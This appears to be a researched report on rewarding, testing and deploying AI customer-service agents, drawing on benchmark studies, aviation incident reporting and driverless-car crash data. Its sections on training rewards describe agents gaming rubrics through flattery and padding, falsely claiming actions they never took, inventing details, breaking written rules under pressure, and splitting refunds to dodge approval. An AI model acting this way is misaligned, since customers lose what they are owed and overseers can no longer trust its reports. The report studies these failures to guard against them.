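With a *preference model*, the reward is R = r(trace), where r is trained on people's choices between pairs of conversations. The usual training method assumes that people prefer one trace to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first trace's score minus the second's. Suppose these people saw the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

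| Trace | Outcome only | Outcome minus penalty | Rubric | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but curt | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B: pays before checking | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: promises but never pays | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking | A and B tie, then C | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, C, A |

Only the penalty puts A alone in first place. B wins under the rubric because the identity criterion doesn't include the word "before". The invented preference scores imply that people would choose C over A about 71% of the time, although C leaves the customer without the money. A scores below the group's average under both the rubric and the preference scores, so training on either would make the only fully correct attempt less likely.

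A more careful trainer could improve both the ratings and the rubric. Raters who saw the tool calls would probably mark C down. If the rubric required the identity check to come before the refund, B would drop to 0.7, but it would still tie with A because its points for courtesy offset the misplaced check. The penalty is also imperfect. B's 0.5 equals the group's average, so this round of training would not discourage it.

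### When only the outcome counts

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the right end state by breaking the procedure. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the simulated shop and airline, and reduced the score for a success to zero if it failed any of six other checks. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it accurately, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

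| Model | Shop, outcome only | Shop, all checks | Airline, outcome only | Airline, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and Mistral's lead over Kimi in the shop disappeared. GPT-5 graded the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 of the airline successes it had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags, but because they checked only flagged successes, we can't tell how many violations GPT-5 missed. Some of the faults were misstatements, such as invented flight details, rather than skipped steps. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action and then didn't carry it out, like the agent in trace C.

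The share of corrupt successes depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with perfect scores (83%). But most of Claude's traces broke a minor rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues also found Claude breaking this rule.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that puts agents in situations where breaking a rule makes the task easier. Its software turned data protection law, the EU's AI Act and security standards into 847 rules that a program or a model could check, and then built 4,128 scenarios from them. In the main test, the agents faced urgent requests that appeared to come from senior managers. The 12 models completed 82% to 98% of the tasks, but their compliance rates were only 18% to 52%.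 The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that an agent kept, weighted by how serious each rule is, not the share of runs in which it broke no rules. GPT-5 completed the most tasks, 98.2%, with a compliance rate of 35.2%. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1%, and completed 91.4% of the tasks.

In a separate comparison of six models without pressure, compliance was between 94% and 99%. A claim of authority alone lowered the average by 49 points. Compliance also varied with how the agents were organised. With the same GPT-4o model, it was 38.5% in a hierarchy of agents, 65.7% in a team that worked from standard operating procedures, and 72.1% for a single agent that reasoned before each action. But the single agent completed only 88.5% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the hierarchy.

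The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios were meant to provoke violations, so these figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues present the results as an example of Goodhart's law, but they didn't train any of the models, so the benchmark can't show that rewarding outcomes caused the violations.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a rule increased the reward. In one task, the agent completed jobs using an outside service, and its instructions clearly limited how many requests it could make. Extra requests produced more real work, and the reward measured that work accurately but ignored the limit.

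| | Before training | Trained on outcome only | Trained on outcome minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit and beat the best lawful score | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Runs that completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Average work done with a higher limit (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

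Training on outcomes taught the model to break a rule it had been given in writing. In another run, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, yet after 128 rounds of training the model profited from one in 97.9% of the test runs that had a limit. A company that puts its policy in the prompt and then trains on results alone could therefore end up with an agent that ignores the policy.

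An outcome reward can also teach an agent to pass its work to someone else. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes a telecom support agent whose early gains came largely from getting the customer to make repairs, while it used its own tools less.

### What a procedure adds

A written procedure makes training traces easy to label. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a program replays each trace and counts the tool calls that the policy would have blocked, given what the agent knew at the time. The model then trains on its own successful traces with no blocked calls, up to eight per task. The same program can supply preferences by ranking a compliant trace above a non-compliant one on the same task, so nobody has to compare conversations by hand. The reward formula subtracts a penalty from the outcome, but this method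 only uses whether the number of blocked calls, v, is zero, so the team didn't have to choose the penalty weight, λ.

Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that software is much better at detecting bad moves than at recognising progress. A program can tell that an agent phoned a customer outside business hours, but it can't easily tell whether a call brought a billing dispute closer to a solution. Penalties for bad moves also provide a training signal when outcome rewards don't. If four attempts at a repair all fail, each gets an outcome reward of zero, but a penalty can still distinguish the attempt that deleted files from the others.

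Li and Shi trained small models on customer-service and system-administration tasks with rules such as "read before you change anything". Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. The full method, which includes penalties, brought violations close to zero. On a harder set of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The model solved only about 10% of those tasks with either reward, so the result can't show whether a penalty would slow down a capable agent.

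The penalties worked only alongside other signals. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, every training run ended with an agent that completed no tasks, because an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing. They also gave credit for required steps and showed the model a few compliant examples, since it can't learn to repeat a step it never tries.

Rewards for individual steps are hard to get right. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on airline service tasks and at first gave 1 point for an action in the answer key, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for changing a record. The larger of their two models passed 54% of the test tasks after this training, compared with 58% before training and 68% when trained with an outcome reward. They attribute about 70% of the 14-point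 gap between the two reward schemes to a lower learning rate, so the step rewards account for only part of it.

But the lookup credit was a mistake, because lookups were equally common in attempts that passed and attempts that failed. After Modecrua and colleagues cut it to zero and penalised record changes that weren't in the answer key, the model reached 69.5%. If an answer key is based on one reading of an unclear policy, as some of the airline's answer keys were, a reward like this would teach the model that reading.

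A procedure also contains prohibitions, which people tend to leave out when they write a scoring guide from scratch. The shop's rule forbids refunds over $100 without approval, and a program can directly penalize any refund that breaks it. Without a written procedure, the trainer has to think of everything the agent shouldn't do.

### Training on a rubric

Rubrics let trainers use reinforcement learning where there is no definite answer to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an ordinary correctness check as a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which using correctness checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

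Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's improvement on a rubric was real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the criteria. Three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as training progressed. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini typically gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or only mentioned the right topic.

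Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the rejected share to between 15% and 28%, but it didn't correct the flaws in the rubric itself. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate.

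The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the balance. All their judges were AI models, though these agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

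*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways models exploit rubrics. The researchers plant known biases in a grader to test whether software detects when a model starts to exploit them.

One of the simpler remedies is to omit grading criteria at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the same trick isn't rewarded every time. Without this, their 8-billion-parameter model's science score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points, while its score from the training grader kept rising. With half of the criteria removed at each step, the average score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. In medicine the gain was only two points. The method slows the decline but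 doesn't stop it, as the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. It also cites earlier evidence that learned preference models have the same weakness. Raising their score beyond a certain point lowers the score from a stronger judge. A program that checks a rule, such as the required order of two tool calls, avoids some of this because flattery doesn't affect its result. But none of these studies trained one model on the same work with both kinds of reward, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

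### What a procedure leaves to the trainer

*Weighing compliance against results.* Shen works out how large the penalty λ for breaking a rule must be. If the best attempt that breaks a rule earns V₁ for its results and the best lawful attempt earns V₂, the lawful one scores higher only if λ is greater than V₁ − V₂. For example, if V₁ is 0.9 and V₂ is 0.7, λ must be more than 0.2. When results are scored from 0 to 1, any λ above 1 is therefore enough in theory.

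But a λ above 1 would also rank trace B below trace C, so the agent that paid the right customer but did the steps in the wrong order would score worse than the one that never paid. The shop might accept that result when the broken rule is about identity checks but not when it is about greetings, and its policy doesn't specify which rules matter most. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives compliance half of the total reward, and a correct answer and closeness to a reference trace a quarter each, but another team could defend quite different weights.

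The trainer also has to decide how to penalize multiple violations. Shen subtracts the same amount however many rules the agent breaks, so violations after the first don't lower the reward any further. Penalizing every violation fixes that, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each rule, as with trace checks.

A penalty can only count breaches of existing rules, so it misses cases the procedure doesn't cover. If the program tests each refund separately, an agent that splits a $120 refund in two to avoid asking a supervisor gets full marks. This loophole would spoil a few results in a test, but in training it could become the agent's standard method, especially if the reward also favours speed.

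The shop could give partial credit for referring an unclear case to a person. If a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a referral earns 0.6, the agent does best by referring any case where its chance of being right is below 60%. This only works if someone later decides what the right answer was. The shop also has to base the 0.6 on the cost of mistakes and staff time, which the refund policy doesn't include.

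The $100 limit might exist to catch fraud, to catch typing errors or to satisfy an auditor. The penalty is the same in each case, so the agent can't learn from it which refunds deserve extra care. Shen's results do show that a model trained with penalties learns more than general caution. When the limit on requests went up, the agent used the extra requests. After training only on resource limits, it also did better than the model trained on outcomes on new tasks where the requirements for evidence changed partway through, completing 89.1% without a violation compared with 53.1%. But the rules were still explicit in those tasks, so they didn't test whether the agent could work out an unwritten purpose.

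### Implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps like these, and faulty rewards in general, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare a reward to a contract. Economists have long known that people can't write a contract covering every situation, because they can't foresee them all, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the facts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A person with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase. She knows that the law, her employer and other people would hold her responsible for breaking it, so her contract has an implied term against doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that any robust solution will require AI systems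 to draw on outside norms similarly.

Part of this argument is weaker when the procedure is mature. Someone who has seen many broken vases will include vases in the rules, and by Kaplow's reasoning, a rule is worth drafting when the disputes it would settle are common. In routine work, the cases the procedure still doesn't cover may be rare enough to refer to a supervisor, much as parties to a contract can leave a question for a court to settle later.

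Maturity doesn't help much with facts that nobody can check, such as whether the customer understood the terms. It can even make matters worse by making some parts of the job easier to reward than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics: teachers paid by test results may spend less time on creative problem-solving. The medical model that became more complete and less accurate had a similar problem. Weakening the reward for the part that is easy to measure can sometimes produce better work overall.

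A long-used policy may also lack a rule against splitting a refund to avoid an approval, because no clerk would do it. Training on that policy would reward an agent for exploiting the omission.

The vase example is less convincing now than it was in 2018. The robot had only its reward to guide it, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, employers and blame, and would probably go around the vase. But it could lose that restraint in further training. Shen's model mostly kept to the limit before such training and mostly broke it afterwards, even though the limit was in its instructions. An unwritten norm would have even less protection, since the model would not be penalized for breaking it.

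## How much of what can go wrong do failure records and test cases cover?

A company can deliberately test an agent only for failures that somebody has seen or imagined. The shop in the refund example could test for split refunds once it had lost money to one or an employee had thought of the trick. Evaluation coverage is the share of situations and failure types in real use that the tests include. Nobody can measure it before the agent is in use, but records of past failures can help raise it, and two simple formulas roughly estimate what the tests and records have missed.

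### Three kinds of failure catalogue

The best-known failure catalogue in aviation grew out of a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

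NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976 to spread such warnings, and has received over 2.3 million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts read each report within five working days. They choose some for closer study, sometimes phone the reporter, and code the incident using a standard set of categories. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, encourages reporting by waiving the penalty for most unintentional violations that people report within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

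Software has the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that make programs and chips insecure. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains it, built the list by collecting flaws found in real code and grouping them into classes. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), a working group of 26 people, many from chip companies and universities, spent a long time defining one recent entry, a weakness in which a chip design behaves differently in simulation than when built. The entry includes examples and ways to detect and reduce the problem. The list had 808 weaknesses in 2019 and 956 in October 2026, when MITRE added 16, so even a well-funded catalogue can still be growing after 20 years.

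Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can be done before anything has gone wrong. A team goes through a machine or process step by step and asks how each step could fail, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice. Engineers usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. Multiplying can give a serious failure the same score as a minor one. A refund to an impostor, rated 8, 2 and 6, scores 96, and so does a missing apology rated 2, 8 and 6. In the version used by American veterans' hospitals, the team rates only severity and probability, from 1 to 4, and then checks whether the hospital already has a control that would stop the failure.

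The failures an FMEA finds also depend heavily on who does the analysis. In 2009 Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber reported that two teams at one hospital had separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's.

### From an accident to a test

A test for the shop's refund agent can be based on the crash of Flight 514, in which someone received permission for one thing and acted as if it covered more. The agent could make the same mistake, because it needs a supervisor's approval for any refund over $100.

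Suppose a verified customer wants refunds for two recent orders, one of $140 and one of $220, and the approval tool takes one order at a time. The agent asks about the $140 order, and a simulated supervisor replies, "Approved, go ahead with the refund." The agent passes if it pays the $140 and holds back the $220 until it has a separate approval. A program can check both conditions from the trace. An agent that never pays a second refund might also pass, so the test needs a second version in which the supervisor explicitly approves both orders and the agent should pay both.

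NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. That matters little here, since even an inaccurate report can describe a mistake an agent might make. But the test author has to decide what the mistake was. Another author might blame the same crash on a warning that reached only one airline, and so test whether agents pass on what they learn. Software such as MANTRA can draft tests from a manual, but few manuals list the ways people have misread them.

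### Three measures of coverage

The shop could measure how much its tests cover by policy clauses, by possible combinations of conditions, or by known types of failure. The refund rule has three clauses and four yes-or-no conditions: whether the agent verified the customer, whether the order arrived in the last 30 days, whether the refund is over $100, and whether a supervisor approved it. These conditions can combine in 16 ways.

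Suppose the shop writes four tests, each with one order and one conversation: a refund the agent should pay, an unverified customer, a late return, and a $120 refund without approval. Suppose also that its failure record has five entries: paying before the identity check, promising a refund but not paying it, splitting a refund, using one order's approval for another order, and paying again when the customer comes back a week later.

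| Measure | What counts as covered | Result for the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | At least one test depends on the clause | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Combinations | A test has that exact set of conditions | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Known failure types | The failure could occur in a test and the checks would detect it | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The shop could truthfully report that its tests cover its whole policy, even though no test includes a second order or a returning customer. The 60% figure is also correct only if the checks cover the order of steps and add up separate payments.

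A field without a written procedure can't calculate the first measure and can calculate the second only after someone decides which conditions matter. It can use the third if it has kept a record of its failures, as programmers have.

### Six tests instead of 1,024

Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, by the same doubling as in ONCOCIN's table of rules. Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of conditions appears in all four ways: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Six tests are enough for ten conditions. In the table, A to J are the conditions, and Y means yes.

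| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | – |
| 4 | Y | – | – | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y |
| 5 | – | Y | – | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y | Y |
| 6 | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | Y |

Test 1 sets every condition to no, which covers the no-no case for every pair. Each condition is yes in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same set of three. Any two of these sets share at least one test, which covers yes-yes, and each set includes a test that the other lacks, which covers yes-no and no-yes. Five tests provide only ten different sets of three, so an eleventh condition needs a seventh test.

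No test has A, F and J all set to yes, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the American standards institute NIST found in 2004 that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures in the software they studied, and that none needed more than six. That is encouraging for ordinary programs, but an agent also reacts to wording and to the order of events, which the table leaves out. The airline's upgrade loophole, for example, came from doing one permitted step after another.

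Pairwise testing can also miss errors in how an agent applies rules like the shop's. If each "yes" is a reason to refuse, tests 2 to 6 each contain six reasons, and an agent that noticed only one would still correctly refuse. The shop should add ten tests with a single reason each. That makes 16 tests, still far fewer than 1,024, and a failure in one of the ten would show which condition the agent had missed.

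### What a clean run of tests can show

If an agent passes every test, its failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose it fails a fraction *p* of the time. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure the shop can be 95% confident that the agent fails in less than about 1% of cases. If the agent handles 100,000 refunds a year, that bound still allows up to about 1,000 mistakes. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

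The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the shop made its 300 tests by rewording ten cases, and the agent's success depends only on the case, the shop effectively has ten tests and the bound is about 26%. Tests chosen for their difficulty can make the agent look worse than it is, and easy tests can make it look better.

The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every failure. Xiao and colleagues' contracts caught only 55% of the recorded violations by one agent. If a shop's checks caught the same share of failures, 300 clean tests would give a bound of 3 / (300 × 0.55), or about 1.8%. The shop has to restart its count of clean tests when it changes the model, the policy or the tools. It also can't count tests that the agent passed only after someone fixed the specific fault that had made it fail them, because those cases are no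 longer chosen independently of the agent's behaviour.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The rule of three limits how often an agent fails but not how many ways it can fail. For that, the shop can use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is roughly

N₁ / N

where N is the number of incidents so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. To see why, imagine removing one incident from the record and asking whether its type appears anywhere else. It doesn't if the type occurred only once, so N₁ / N is the share of incidents that would look new compared with all the others. If the shop has recorded 200 incidents and ten types have occurred once, the next incident has about a 5% chance of being something new.

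This estimate can be badly wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,211 debates in which groups of AI models discussed a question for several rounds and got it wrong. Software gave the failures 15,087 labels, and only one kind, sycophancy, occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be 1 / 15,087, or less than 0.01%. But when people described the errors in 200 of the debates without seeing the list of labels, 6.6% of what they described fitted none of the detailed labels, and 1.9% didn't fit even a broad category.

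The likely reason is that the software had instructions to drop "tiny one-off labels", which are what the formula counts. The labels also overlap. In 1,053 debates, models agreed largely because others did, which is close to sycophancy but had a different label. Anyone using the estimate should keep the one-off incidents and decide how finely to divide the types before counting, because a few broad categories will make almost any record look complete. MITRE's *2025 methodology* describes choosing too general an entry as a common mistake when people match security flaws to CWE.

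Good and Turing's formula assumes that incidents are sampled at random and that the mix of incidents doesn't change, but voluntary reports aren't a random sample. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure distributions or trends, because people may not know about the system or may not think an incident serious enough to report. Applied to ASRS, the formula would estimate the chance that the next report is of a new type, which could be quite different from the chance that the next dangerous mistake in the air is of a new type. A new model or tool can also cause failures that were impossible when the record began. And the formula gives every type equal weight, though a type that nobody has seen may do the most harm.

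### Do catalogues of human failure fit agents?

NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) lists human factors that analysts can attach to an incident. The table compares five of them with results from earlier experiments on agents, though the matches are rough judgements.

| Human factor in ASRS | Closest problem in agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Communication breakdown | Agents in a team ignore or withhold information | Good |
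| Training or qualification | The model never learned a company's conventions | Good |
| Distraction | Irrelevant tools made one model less successful | Partial |
| Time pressure | Agents broke more rules when an apparent manager made an urgent request | Partial |
| Fatigue | None with the same cause | Poor |

Even when an agent's failure closely matches a recorded human one, the human remedy may be wrong for the agent. An airline can give a distracted pilot fewer duties near landing, while a company would remove the tools a distracted agent doesn't need. The catalogue of human failures is therefore more useful for finding situations to test than for explaining why an agent failed.

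Researchers have begun to catalogue agents' failures from their traces. The standard catalogue is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. The team developed the types from 150 traces, and annotators agreed closely on how to apply them (κ = 0.88). An accident investigator would recognise some of them, but others, such as restarting a conversation partway through or losing its history, have no close equivalent in a cockpit.

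MAST leaves out a lot. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults, into 65 types. About two-thirds of the failures from each source belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The two sources also gave very different pictures:

| Type of failure | Share in research papers | Share on GitHub |
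|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

A company that took its tests only from research papers would probably test planning thoroughly but rarely check what the agent does when a service is down. The shares of each fault type in GitHub reports aren't the true rates either, because programmers report the faults they can see, and a broken connection is much easier to see than a bad plan.

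Li and colleagues then checked their list against 69 failures from papers published later, and 68 fitted. This is a better test of the list than its size, but not a very strict one, because the failures came from only 12 papers and the list includes general labels for cases that fit nothing more specific. Two people who separately sorted 150 of the GitHub failures by type agreed only moderately well (κ = 0.65).

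Failure catalogues also depend on how people set up the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no MAST counterpart, and three of MAST's types can't arise because the agents have no shared conversation to lose. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs its own list of failure types, which software can write from the system's traces without human annotators. MAST was still a strong baseline in that paper's experiments, so a company could reasonably start with the general list and add its own types.

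A trace reveals a failure only if somebody recognises it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes faults in a working agent system that people discovered hours to months later, while every automatic detector reported no problems. One practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) said that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, are even less likely to include mistakes like these. They help identify serious harms to test for, but usually contain no trace showing which step went wrong.

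### Starting without a catalogue

A consulting firm has no ASRS, but it can ask experienced consultants how projects go wrong. It should ask them separately, because the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many types of failure they all missed. Suppose one consultant lists 20 types and another lists 15, with ten on both lists. The second consultant listed half of the types the first did. If she also listed half of all the types that exist, there are about 30, and the two lists together contain 25 of them. Consultants with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

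The firm can also draw a random sample of finished projects and have people check them for unreported failures. This is slower than collecting complaints, but only a sample like this comes close to the random draws that both formulas assume. It should include some projects that are a year or two old, since the harm from bad strategic advice can take that long to appear.

After that, the firm can introduce the agent in stages. At first it might only draft market analyses for a consultant to check against the sources, and later send routine ones to clients itself. At each stage, reviewers record every failure, including one-offs, and turn each new type into a test before the agent gets more freedom. Reports will soon start to repeat earlier ones. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* notes that many submissions only remind organisations of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid,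 so the firm should spend most of its effort on new types of failure.

The agent's traces are recorded automatically, but a consultant who approved a bad analysis may prefer not to mention it. The FAA had this problem when it started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme received no reports in six months. The pilots' union argued that the regulator could not be the one to receive them, and NASA took over. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that individual airlines have since set up similar programmes for their own staff. A firm could do the same by sending reports about its agent to someone who neither chose the agent nor decides the reviewers' pay.

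## What risk remains when the agent is deployed?

A refund agent that has passed its tests can still pay the wrong people, and it may do so thousands of times before anybody checks. This residual risk has four parts. The agent can break a sound rule, such as by paying before checking the customer's identity. It can follow a rule that is wrong or outdated, such as a 30-day return limit that the shop extended last month. It can meet a case the written procedure doesn't cover and choose badly. Finally, any of these failures can go unnoticed, which usually makes them more expensive.

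A written procedure helps most when an agent breaks a rule, because a program can look for violations. It helps much less when the rule itself is wrong, because the checks come from the same text. If the procedure still contains an old return limit, an agent that applies that limit to every customer will pass every check.

### Adding up the harm

Going unnoticed is something that can happen to any failure, so it needs its own term in the sum:

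H = N × (p₁c + p₂c + p₃c + qL)

H is the expected harm in a year, and N is the number of cases the agent finishes without a person reviewing them. In each case, p₁ is the chance that the agent breaks a sound rule, p₂ that it follows a wrong one, and p₃ that it mishandles something the text doesn't cover. Each failure costs c to put right. q is the chance that a case contains a failure nobody notices in time, and L is the extra damage such a failure does.

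The table applies this to a large retailer's refund agent and a consulting firm's strategy agent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Refund agent | Strategy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Cases finished without review (N) | 900,000 | 10 |
| Breaks a sound rule (p₁) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Follows a wrong rule (p₂) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mishandles an uncovered case (p₃) | 0.3% | 18% |
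| Share of each kind that goes unnoticed | 10%, 90%, 40% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Chance of an unnoticed failure (q) | 0.35% | 10% |
| Cost of putting a failure right (c) | $10 | $2,000 |
| Extra damage if unnoticed (L) | $100 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm per unreviewed case | $0.45 | $10,400 |
| Expected harm per year (H) | $405,000 | $104,000 |

An unreviewed strategy report causes about 23,000 times as much expected harm as an unreviewed refund. But the refund agent causes nearly four times as much expected harm over the year, because it issues 900,000 unreviewed refunds while the strategy agent produces only ten unreviewed reports. Several changes would reverse the annual ranking, though some that seem important would not.

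| Change | Refund agent | Strategy agent |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy agent finishes 50 reports alone | $405,000 | $520,000 |
| The retailer handles a fifth as many refunds | $81,000 | $104,000 |
| Human reviewers miss 10% of the failures in both fields | $416,000 | $492,000 |
| The retailer corrects every wrong rule | $225,000 | $104,000 |
| The strategy agent fails a quarter as often and finishes 50 reports alone | $405,000 | $130,000 |

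The ranking reverses once the consulting firm lets its agent finish 39 of the 200 reports alone. It also reverses if reviewers miss some failures, whereas the first calculation assumed they catch them all. Missed failures add $11,000 to the refund total but about $388,000 to the strategy total, because nearly all the strategy reports depend on human review. A 10% miss rate for strategy advice is probably optimistic, given how often MYCIN's expert evaluators disagreed.

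Wrong rules cause 44% of the refund agent's harm, although they are its rarest kind of failure. That harm can also be concentrated in a single year, which an average doesn't show. A bad rule that causes errors in 2% of refunds one year and none in the next nine has the same ten-year average as one that causes errors in 0.2% every year, but the retailer could lose a lot of customers because of the bad year.

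### Driverless cars on streets and freeways

Few companies could fill in a table like this from real data. Driving comes closer than most work, since it has a written code and police record many of the crashes. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. The taxis were still in about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that American regulators estimate go unreported. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74%.

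An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers Waymo is compared with.

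In November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

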